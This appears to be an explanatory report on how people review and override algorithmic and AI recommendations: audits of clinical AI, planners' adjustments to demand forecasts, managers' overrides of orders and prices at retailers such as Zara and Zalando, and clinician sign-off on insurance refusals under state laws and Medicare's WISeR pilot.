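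A random audit applies a blind second reading to a small sample of cases, usually after the decision has taken effect. The sample has to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, because auditors who look only at overrides and complaints will miss the errors that everyone accepted. No one seems to have tested in a trial whether audits make reviewers of AI more careful, so the main argument for them is that they can find problems such as the pattern of wrong ratings at the drug manufacturer's packaging site.

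Audits are an inefficient way to measure the share of AI errors that physicians catch when the AI makes few errors. Suppose the AI gets 1 percent of renewals wrong and the physician catches 60 percent of those errors. An auditor who re-examines 500 renewals will find only about two errors that the physician missed. Planting 50 errors gives a much better estimate for less work, but an audit can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

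### What the safeguards cost in time

A 30-second wait for the AI adds little to a ten-minute diagnosis, but it doubles the time per renewal for a physician who clears 120 an hour. The table estimates the extra time for 1,000 renewals, which take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. The figures for answering first and for explanations use measurements from the trials, and the other assumptions are invented.

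| Safeguard | Assumption | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI | Each renewal takes 15% longer | 1.3 hours |
| Warnings | 10% of renewals get a warning, and each of these takes two more minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Step-by-step explanations | The physician reads 126 more words per renewal, at 240 words a minute | 8.8 hours |
| Planted errors | 10 planted renewals at 30 seconds each | 5 minutes |
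| Blind second reading | 30 seconds per renewal, plus two minutes for the 5% that need arbitration | 10 hours |
| Random audit | 20 renewals at five minutes each | 1.7 hours |

The 15 percent figure comes from Everett and colleagues. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, each case took 631 seconds when the AI went first and 723 seconds when the clinician did. With everyone included, the difference was 57 seconds and could have been due to chance. The added time for a renewal could be much greater, because a physician who now just clicks "approve" would have to start reading the record. Most of the benefit would also come from that reading.

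Explanations also take time to read. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its plain ones. A physician with 30 seconds per renewal will not read them, so in practice the explanations may not prevent any errors. A link to the one laboratory result that matters would take far less time to check.

Planted errors can also slow people down slightly on ordinary cases. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students took about 8 percent longer to decide that no target was present. For 1,000 renewals, the same slowdown would add about 40 minutes to the five minutes in the table.

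Blind second readings take more time than any other safeguard, even where they are routine. In breast screening, the Swedish researchers' figures work out at about 45 hours of second reading for each extra cancer found. A prescription service could limit blind readings to the 10 percent of renewals with a warning, which would cut the extra ten hours to about one if the share needing arbitration stayed the same. It would then have to draw some of its random audits from the renewals without a warning, because those would otherwise get no second check.

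## Correcting demand forecasts

Demand planners, who check sales forecasts at manufacturers and retailers, often change forecasts they should have left alone. In the clinical trials, by contrast, the main danger was that people accepted wrong advice.

### From forecast to stock

A yoghurt maker must buy milk and book time on its production lines before it knows how much the shops will order. It forecasts demand for each product, subtracts the stock in its warehouse, adds a reserve for surprises (*safety stock*) and schedules production of that amount. Sales, marketing, finance and production staff usually contribute to the forecast through a process called sales and operations planning.

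*The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) describes how a large British retailer of household and other everyday goods forecasts demand. The retailer's software uses 120 weeks of sales, the year's promotion plans and a calendar of events to forecast each product's weekly sales in each shop. Planners can change these forecasts before the software splits them into daily figures. The company uses the forecasts to order from suppliers, control stock and schedule staff. It needs forecasts 6 to 34 weeks ahead, depending on whether a product is imported and whether it is on promotion.

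Planners can step in at several points. They can correct the software's data and assumptions, for example by telling it that a promotion has moved to another week. They can also choose the forecasting model for a product. Sroginis cites an experiment in which people chose models about as well as a standard statistical procedure and avoided the worst model more consistently. Most often, planners change the finished forecast. Overriding the order that the software then calculates is a separate decision.

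### Forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is the gain or loss in accuracy when a person adjusts a computer-made forecast:

forecast value added = error of the computer's forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100 cases, the planner raises this to 120, and the shops sell 108. The computer's forecast was 8 cases too low and the planner's was 12 too high, so the forecast value added is −4. The planner was right to expect sales above 100 but added too much, and any increase of less than 16 cases would have helped. In general, a change improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the computer's error.

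Unlike a catch rate, this measure doesn't require anyone to decide which forecasts count as wrong. But the company must save the computer's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual sales. The British retailer could retrieve its adjusted forecasts only for one week ahead, and only for the past six months, so it could not check how much its planners had improved the longer-range forecasts it used for ordering. Sales figures can also understate demand, because a shop that sells out after 108 cases might have sold 120 if it had stocked more.

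### How often adjustments help

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, although the results varied between datasets. Planners who raised a forecast were more likely to make it worse, while those who lowered one usually improved it, especially if the cut was large.

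Optimism probably explains part of this difference. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) had already found that upward changes went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones. Planners may also need less reason to raise a forecast than to lower it. They may add a few cases to guard against empty shelves, but make a large cut only after specific bad news, such as a cancelled promotion. One remedy is to have forecasters break their figures down into specific sources of demand. This reduced both errors and optimistic bias in a manufacturing study summarised in the American Accounting Association's *The Folly of Forecasting*.

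The share of changes that help is an incomplete measure because some changes do far more damage than others. Sroginis reconstructed the British retailer's computer forecasts and estimated that 69 percent of downward changes and 55 percent of upward ones had reduced the error. The median downward change reduced the error by 25 percent and the median upward change by 4 percent. But some changes missed so badly that, on average, the error was about four times the original after an upward change and twice the original after a downward one.

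Planners can contribute most when they have information the algorithm lacks. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) gives a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what prompts an adjustment. A wet weekend that reduced last week's ice cream sales is, on its own, a poor reason to cut next week's forecast.

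A company can also correct the planners' adjustments. Fildes and colleagues found that adjusted forecasts improved when a statistical procedure removed their bias. For example, if a planner's increases are usually twice as large as they should be, the software could halve them.

### Counting the same discount twice

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts from a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners changed about 5 percent of them, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Only half of the changes improved the forecast, and on average the planners did not make the forecasts more accurate.

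A planner who tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each forecast would also choose the right direction half the time. Large random changes would improve the forecast less than half the time, because many would overshoot. Since the planners made many large changes, they probably had some useful knowledge, but their mistakes cancelled out the benefit of it. As in the pooled studies, large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and more accurate.

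Planners tended to adjust forecasts for weather and discounts that the AI had already factored in, counting them twice. The software could make this mistake less likely by listing what the forecast already includes. When planners had information that the AI lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast could rise above 70 percent.

The planners may have made few changes for reasons other than trust in the AI. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an older article, describes a food manufacturer whose forecasters changed 91 percent of their forecasts and a retailer whose four forecasters changed about 8 percent. The retailer had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so its staff may have lacked the time to change more. Reviewing forecasts can also take a lot of staff time. A pharmaceutical company in the same article held 17 review meetings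 a month, which took about 80 staff hours.

### When planners know the forecast comes from an AI

Planners also react differently to the same mistake if they believe an AI made it. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study using about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI.

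In the laboratory, McKinley and colleagues found that calling the system an AI made no significant difference by itself. But when the forecasts were poor, participants made larger adjustments if they thought the forecasts came from an AI. The researchers attribute this to people expecting more of AI and therefore being more disappointed when it does badly.

Planners at the retailer showed the same stronger reaction to poor performance and also made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts overall. The larger adjustments are harder to interpret because the system itself changed along with its label, and some planners may have been wary of any new system.

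The planners lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved, so they were not simply averse to algorithms. By contrast, few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their AI was failing. Planners may notice failures more easily because they can compare each forecast with actual sales.

A larger adjustment is also not always a mistake. If an AI's forecasts are consistently 20 percent too low, a planner should raise them until somebody fixes the system. But a disappointed planner may mistake one bad week for a pattern. In the article by McKinley and colleagues, co-author John Aloysius advises planners to step in only when they know about a special event that is missing from the system's data, such as a supplier's strike or unusual weather. At the grocery retailer, though, the AI's forecasts already accounted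 for weather, so a planner would need to check for that before adjusting them.

### A field experiment on profit

The most favourable evidence for human adjustments comes from a spare parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested whether the chain's merchants, who manage its product range, should be able to override demand forecasts. Merchants could change the expected sales, but an algorithm used the forecasts to calculate stock. For comparison, other products went through the same process without human changes. The overrides raised profit by 4.92 percent on average.

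Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix covers 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants, and shows how the changes affected accuracy. If an error is the forecast minus actual demand, then:

change in error variance = variance of the merchants' changes + 2 × covariance of the changes with the algorithm's errors

The first term is always positive because every set of changes adds some noise. The changes make forecasts more accurate only if they remove more error than they add. At the chain, they added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130. These figures imply that for every unit a merchant added, the algorithm's forecast had been about 0.87 units too low on average. The break-even ratio is 0.5. In the yoghurt example, the planner added 20 cases when the forecast was 8 too low, a ratio of 0.4.

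The gains were concentrated in a small share of products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin, calculated as the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the margin per unit. The top 10 percent produced 66 percent of the net gain in profit. The top 30 percent produced 107 percent, because overrides on some lower-ranked products lost money. Merchants had overridden the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products, whether their gross margin was high or low. The chain could probably have kept the whole benefit by having merchants review only the top 30 percent, although other companies would need to find their own cut-off.

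Merchants' changes also helped more with products in their growth phase than with established ones. For growth-phase products, the forecasts' mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 61 percent lower with the changes than under automation. For established products, the changes made almost no difference to accuracy. An algorithm has less sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that managers' overrides of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer were also more valuable for new products.

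Greater accuracy and higher profit did not always occur together. Changes to forecasts for products from large suppliers raised profit more than changes to those for products from small suppliers, but neither group's forecasts became measurably more accurate. A company that judges its planners only by forecast value added could therefore discourage some profitable changes.

The forecast horizon may also matter. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people added most to AI forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. The car-parts managers, however, did better than the model when demand was volatile, so uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which forecasts a person should review.

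### Where planners' knowledge should enter

Planners may know that an event is coming without knowing how much it will change sales. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports experiments in which forecasters saw the average sales increase from promotions, but other information distracted them from it. This suggests that planners should enter the event in the software and let it estimate the effect. If a planner marks next week as a school holiday, for example, the software can look up how much yoghurt the shop sold in earlier holidays.

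*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested a method of this kind, called Human-Guided Learning, in a laboratory experiment and a field study. The method was more accurate than having people adjust the finished forecast. It was also more accurate than using human judgement as an input to the model, so entering knowledge early is not enough on its own. In Human-Guided Learning the planner only reports the event, while in a similar method the planner also estimates its strength (Walton College, *Using automation as a tool in forecasting*). The two methods performed about equally well.

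Giving planners this option every day can cause problems, as it did at the British retailer. Sroginis uses the term *model tuning* for changes that people make while building the model. At this company, planners added markers for events such as "Back to college", and the software estimated the effect of each one. Each marker applied to every shop, so adding one took little effort. In the six shops that Sroginis studied, 92 percent of the 197,007 sales records, each for one product in one shop, had at least one event marker. Some had as many as 31, with only 111 weeks of data to estimate their effects. Almost half of the tuning involved products with three or fewer weeks of sales history, which was too little to estimate any effect.

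With so many markers, a model can fit chance variation as if it were the effect of an event (*overfitting*). Because the company had not saved its original computer forecasts, Sroginis compared the company's final forecasts with those of a simple model that gives more weight to recent sales and accounts for promotions. The table shows forecast errors relative to each product's average sales (lower is better). Each row covers different products and weeks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

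| What the planners did | Company's final forecast | Simple model, no event markers | Simple model, all event markers | Simple model, significant markers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added event markers | 121.80 | 41.75 | 41.75 | 37.74 |
| Changed the forecast in all shops | 89.48 | 19.07 | 18.52 | 15.21 |
| Added markers, then changed the forecast in all shops | 267.07 | 62.32 | 62.08 | 60.02 |
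| Cut a promotion forecast in one shop | 13.44 | 18.18 | 19.54 | 18.06 |

Adding all the event markers to the simple model did not make it more accurate for weeks whose forecasts planners had adjusted. Keeping only the statistically significant markers, on average 11 percent of them, reduced the error by about 10 percent. About 5 percent of markers with no real effect would appear significant by chance, so the share that captured a real effect may be even smaller. Sroginis also selected the markers using the full sales history, including the weeks used to test the forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

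The company's forecasts were least accurate when planners added event markers and then changed the resulting forecast. A planner who marks Christmas as an event and then raises the forecast for Christmas may be counting the same customers twice. The markers and changes may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, though, since the company's software used a different model. A few extreme entries may also have contributed. One change raised a forecast by 42,844 percent, which could be a typing mistake or the result of a starting forecast close to zero.

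Cutting a promotion forecast for a single shop worked much better, even though planners were changing the finished number. The error was 26 percent lower than the simple model's. This improvement does not seem to come from the company's software, which did worse than the simple model in promotion weeks when planners left its forecasts alone. The planners may have known something about the shop. But they often cut forecasts by 50 percent or more, and such large, repeated corrections suggest that the software overestimates promotions. If so, fixing it would save planners the work.

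Sroginis proposes that the software ask planners whether they expect an event to affect the forecast once or repeatedly. They should add a marker for a recurring event and adjust the forecast directly for a one-off. A school holiday would get a marker once the shop has sales figures for a few earlier holidays. The software could remove the marker if it did not improve forecasts for weeks outside the data used to fit the model. A burst water pipe that closes the shop for three days has no useful history, so the planner should cut that week's forecast by hand.

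## Overriding recommended orders and prices

A planner who changes a forecast still lets the software calculate the order, but one who overrides the recommended order also replaces the software's trade-off between running out of a product such as yoghurt and having to throw some away. Pricing software makes a similar trade-off between earning more on each sale and clearing stock. A manager who overrides a recommendation can therefore be right about demand and still make the order or price worse.

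Suppose the software recommends 40 cases of yoghurt and the planner orders 25. The planner may know that the school next door closes on Wednesday. They may have a bonus that depends on low waste, or too few staff to unload 40 cases. Or they may not believe the figure. The company's records show the same cut of 15 cases whatever the reason.

A company can test whether such cuts help by choosing at random which ones to carry out and comparing the results with those of the cuts it ignores. It can also look at when cuts happen to find out why people make them. Cuts based on local knowledge should cluster in particular shops and weeks, while distrust is more likely to produce a cut whenever the recommendation looks high. If cuts become more common just before the company calculates its waste bonuses, incentives are a likely explanation. These patterns are only clues, because people can have several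 motives at once.

### When managers know something the software does not

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a randomised test at a US car-parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing products from stores where they sold badly. The merchants who choose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. For 12 months, the retailer let the merchants' decisions stand in some stores and followed the software in others, choosing the stores at random for each product.

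The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent for products in their growth phase. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were mature or declining, and the software made better decisions for those.

The researchers think that merchants did better on new parts because they could ask suppliers about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, who buys them directly from the manufacturer, so the retailer's software has few sales to learn from. A merchant can still ask someone at the manufacturer how a part is selling. Interviews confirmed that such conversations are common, although that does not prove they caused the higher profit. A company that wants a rule for overrides can use the product's age, which is easier to check than a merchant's contacts.

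Merchants did better overall in the forecast experiment at the spare parts chain, where they changed the expected sales and left the stock calculation to an algorithm. The decisions differ too much for a direct comparison, but George Mason University suggests a similar division of work for the car-parts retailer, in which merchants would choose which products to sell and the algorithm would allocate them among the stores.

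Managers may also know about costs that are not included in the software. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues studied 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones, and how often they did so depended on factors such as shelf space and the number of items per case. This pattern suggested that managers were accounting for the work of handling stock in the store and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves might bring, neither of which was included in the software.

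A quieter Saturday suits the manager but can also save the chain money, so it is hard to tell whether managers change orders out of self-interest or useful knowledge. The chain may not need to know which if it can add the missing costs to the software. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock.

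Overrides may also compensate for a simple algorithm. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a Chinese chain that introduced order recommendations, based on a moving average of past sales, in some stores but not others. Service levels, a measure of how reliably a shop has what customers want, rose by 2.9 percent without extra stock. According to Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, managers also spent about 45 minutes a day on ordering instead of 72.

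Managers often ordered popular products earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended because they expected demand to rise. Chong gives the example of ordering more drinks for a heatwave. Managers tended to delay orders for slow sellers because they worried about being left with too much stock.

Li and colleagues conclude that the managers' judgement complemented the algorithm. But they compared stores that had recommendations with stores that had none, so the results show the combined benefit of software and managers, not whether the managers improved on the software. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an earlier version of the research, was less favourable to the managers. It describes a "compliance trap", in which managers departed most from the recommendations when the algorithm was precise and complied more when it was imprecise and their own judgement would have been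 most useful.

### Old habits and misread sales figures

Fashion retailer Zara has software that recommends price cuts for its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that managers often ignored the recommendations when Zara introduced the software more widely. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61 percent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 percent where franchisees did. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20 percent.

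Managers seem to have overridden the recommended prices because they were still using their rule from before the software arrived, which was to cut a price if the stock would not sell out before the sale ended. They also cut prices to merge two price categories into one, which left them with fewer decisions. Their incentive pay does not explain the overrides as well, because it rose with revenue, which the software was also designed to maximise.

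A higher price can bring in more money even if it leaves some stock unsold. In an invented example, a shop has 100 jackets. At €40 it would sell 70 of them and take €2,800, while at €25 it would sell all 100 and take €2,500. The software would recommend €40, but a manager who dislikes leftover jackets would choose €25.

The managers' decisions fit the old rule. For each extra week the stock would last, they were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation. Workload had opposite effects on company and franchise managers. Each extra price category in a product group made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. A heavier workload seems to make some people rely on a familiar rule and others on the software.

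Zara tried two changes to the managers' screens. In 2011 it added a revenue measure (clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices), which had no measurable effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier, so that managers could tell whether a number was good. Franchise managers then followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

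The second change probably helped, but the evidence has weaknesses. Zara introduced it everywhere at once, and the managers of its own stores, who served as the comparison group, had helped to shape the new screen. The franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations improved by about 15 points, while those who had followed the most fell by about 5. Some of that could have happened without the change, because people with extreme scores tend to move closer to the average the next time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the revenue measure was generally higher in 2013 than in 2010, though they could not isolate the new screens' effect.

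A misread sales figure can also lead to a bad override. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three shops of a European supermarket chain. When a product had sold out in the previous week, staff reduced the recommended order in 21 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent otherwise. This is surprising, since a shop that has just run out would seem to need more.

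The researchers attribute this to *censorship bias*, or treating sales as if they were demand. Suppose a shop sells 30 cases of yoghurt and runs out on Thursday. The software estimates that the shop could have sold 40 and recommends ordering 40. The planner sees sales of 30, thinks the recommendation is too high and cuts it. The staff in the study had a fixed salary, a bonus based on the shop's profit and no personal sales targets, so their pay gave them little reason to risk empty shelves.

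When staff cut a recommended order, the estimated chance of a stockout was 37 percent if the product had recently sold out and 15 percent if it had not. Much of this gap arises because products that have just sold out tend to sell out again whatever staff do, but cuts also did more harm after a stockout. Although cuts to forecasts often improve accuracy, a company should be suspicious of a cut to an order for a product that has just sold out.

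### Predicting which overrides will pay

Online fashion retailer Zalando has tested whether software can identify good overrides in advance. Its pricing algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 discount levels and chooses a discount for each country, usually every week. Prices do not vary by customer. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can then lower a price further. They know about new trends but have to set the same discount in every country, even if demand differs.

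Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments at Zalando, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. They rated each override by comparing the profit margins that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, all with overrides rated in the lower half. The researchers blocked the overrides for randomly selected product groups without telling the category managers.

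The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rating. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that had an override.

| Effect of blocking on | First experiment, lower-rated overrides | Second experiment, all overrides | Second experiment, lower-rated half | Second experiment, higher-rated half |
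|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (may be chance) | +11% (may be chance) | −32% |

Blocking the higher-rated overrides reduced profit by 32 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 11 to 54 percent), so those overrides had been raising Zalando's profit. For the lower-rated half, the first experiment clearly favoured blocking, but the second was inconclusive. Together, the results support blocking the lower-rated overrides and allowing the rest, although neither experiment tested that combined policy.

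The 237 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks. With the overrides in place, some groups of products would have made a loss and others a profit, so the average used for comparison was probably small. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Blocking the overrides left Zalando with more unsold clothes, which it may have had to sell at a lower price later in the season.

The software can rate a manager's price well even though the algorithm did not choose it. Huelden and colleagues believe this happens because Zalando restricts the algorithm, for example by capping how much a price can change in a week, while managers can go beyond those limits. If they are right, some of the benefit of overrides may come from exceeding the limits, and Zalando could get part of it by loosening them. But the limits protect against large mistakes when a forecast is uncertain. It may be safer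 to allow exceptions only when a manager proposes the larger discount and the software rates it well.

### Changing the instruction instead

A company that can predict an override can change the recommendation before anyone sees it. Software in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which slowed packing.

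They distinguish between *information deviations*, in which the worker knows of a better solution, and *complexity deviations*, in which the worker cannot or does not want to follow the instruction exactly. A complexity deviation can occur when the software chooses a box that holds everything only in one particular arrangement. A packer who cannot find that arrangement has to fetch a larger box and start again.

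Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new or the old software. Among the packages the model picked out, the share switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. A company considering this approach would have to weigh the time saved against any extra cardboard and lorry space.

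The packers' overrides showed Alibaba which instructions were hard to carry out, whether or not the packers were better than the software at choosing boxes. The supermarket managers' early orders similarly showed the cost of shelving stock on a busy day. But some overrides should not be copied. If a supermarket trained its software to imitate staff who cut orders after a stockout, the software would learn to leave shelves empty. A company should therefore check that an override improves results before building it into the system.

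### Rules for overrides

A company can limit overrides by size or by circumstance. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* simulates three such limits using 842 cuts that staff made to recommended orders in two other shops. Of these, 154 led to a stockout. The boundary between small and large cuts was the average cut, eight units.

| Rule | Cuts blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Change in profit from sales | Change in cost of holding stock |
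|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block small cuts | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Block large cuts | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Block cuts within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The profit on a product averaged about four times the cost of holding it, so a 1 percent rise in profit would offset roughly a 4 percent rise in stock costs. By that measure, blocking small cuts would have lost money, while blocking large ones would have made a modest gain. Blocking cuts after a stockout would have worked best. Its benefits would have been more than four times the cost, and it would have affected the fewest decisions.

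Even the best rule would have blocked 77 cuts that had done no harm. The simulation also left out how people would respond. Staff who could not cut today's order might cut tomorrow's instead. A customer who found one ready meal sold out might buy another, and the shop would then lose less from a stockout than the researchers assumed.

A strict limit on the size of changes also stops planners from making large changes when they most need to, such as cutting an order to zero because a burst pipe has closed the shop. The company could instead require a second person to approve large changes, but this only helps if that person examines them. At Zalando, pricing managers had to approve the category managers' discounts, but they did so in batches that could contain thousands of products and checked only the overall level of discounts.

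Another option is to require the planner to pick a reason from a short list of *reason codes*. The list is most useful if each reason leads to a different check.

| Reason for the override | What the company can check | What it can change if the reason is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Local event | Whether sales changed in this shop but not in similar ones | Add the event to the forecasting data |
| Wrong stock record | The number of cases on the shelf and in the storeroom | Correct the record and recalculate the order |
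| Too little space or staff | The delivery schedule and staff rota | Include handling costs in the software |
| Recommendation looks wrong | Whether the recommendation or the override came closer to what the shop needed | Fix the software, or explain its calculation better |

None of the experiments in this section tested reason codes, and people may choose whichever reason is quickest to select or least likely to attract questions. If a convenience store manager overrides 50 orders a day and spends ten seconds on each reason, the codes take more than eight minutes a day, nearly a third of the time the Chinese chain's system saved. Asking only about large or unusual overrides would take less time. A company should also avoid punishing people for choosing "recommendation looks wrong", because they would then stop reporting faults in the software.

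The software can also explain its recommendations. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* suggests showing managers the forecast results of different actions side by side. At Zara, that could mean showing how much revenue the company would lose by selling every jacket. These experiments used forecasting and optimisation software, though, whereas a language model could write a persuasive justification for every price. The clinical trials suggest that this might also discourage good overrides.

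Feedback on past overrides lets managers learn when to override while keeping their freedom to do so. After a delivery has sold, the company can show the manager the recommended order, the override and the sales, with an estimate of lost sales if the shop ran out. Without that estimate, the feedback could strengthen censorship bias, because a manager who cut an order to 30 and sold out would see sales of exactly 30, even if demand was higher.

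Price overrides are harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe how many jackets would have sold at the price the manager rejected. Comparing a manager's results with last year's, as Zara did, also doesn't separate the effect of the manager's decisions from the effects of fashion and weather. A fairer method is for the company to ignore a small random share of overrides and compare the results with those of the overrides it follows, as the car-parts retailer and Zalando did. This costs money whenever the company ignores a good override, and managers may resent it if they find out later, so the company should tell them beforehand. It should also exclude safety overrides, such as stopping the sale of a product that may contain an undeclared allergen.

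The most restrictive option is to allow overrides only for new or unusual products. The car-parts experiment supports this, since merchants increased profit on growing products and reduced it on the rest. This restriction also saves staff time, because nobody has to review thousands of ordinary recommendations. But unusual events can also affect established products. For example, years of yoghurt sales data don't help when the shop's fridge breaks. The company could therefore also allow overrides when staff report a specific event, until that event is over.

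## Human sign-off on insurance refusals

Unlike store managers, who often change too much when they override an algorithm, people who review insurance refusals may change too little. Under *prior authorization*, an insurer has to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The physician's office sends the patient's records, and the insurer checks them against its coverage rules. Much of this work is matching documents to criteria, so insurers have a strong reason to automate it.

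Many regulators allow software to approve a request but allow only a clinician to refuse one, because a wrong refusal can leave a sick person untreated, while a wrong approval wastes money and may expose a patient to an unnecessary procedure. The same reasoning applies to a label checker that may stop the printer but not release a label.

The rule protects patients only if the clinician catches most of the wrong refusals. Nobody checks the approvals, so wrong ones go through.

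### Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two disputes from 2023 made these refusals a political issue. In one, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match the test or treatment. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening patient files. These patients had already received their care, so the refusals concerned payment. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple code-matching, not AI, and that it sped up payment. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue.

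UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimated how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families sued in Minnesota, alleging that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care against physicians' advice. The medical news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and good faith to proceed. Neither the California nor the Minnesota ruling decided whether the refusals were wrong.

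### SB 1120 and similar state laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make those decisions. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output only on data about groups of other patients. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance, and regulators may inspect the software.

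Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited insurers from using automated systems to wholly or partly make a refusal, and its insurance commissioner may audit how insurers use these systems. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

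These three laws describe a proper review, but none sets a minimum review time or makes insurers publish how often clinicians reject the software's proposal. To find out whether a clinician had considered the patient's history, a regulator would have to ask for the computer logs.

State insurance laws also do not apply to traditional Medicare, through which the US government pays directly for the care of people who are 65 or older or have a disability. A 40-year-old in Arizona with private insurance may therefore have different protection from a 70-year-old neighbour on Medicare.

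### A Medicare request, step by step

Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A technology company in each state reviews requests for a short list of services, such as spinal injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

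Yaver (2026), though a critic, acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* the argument that more checks are needed because paying a fee for every service gives providers a reason to order more. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. The WISeR pilot excludes emergencies and services where delay would put patients at substantial risk.

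When a physician recommends a spinal injection for a patient in Washington, the clinic can send a request to the contractor directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The clinic can also give the injection without asking, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

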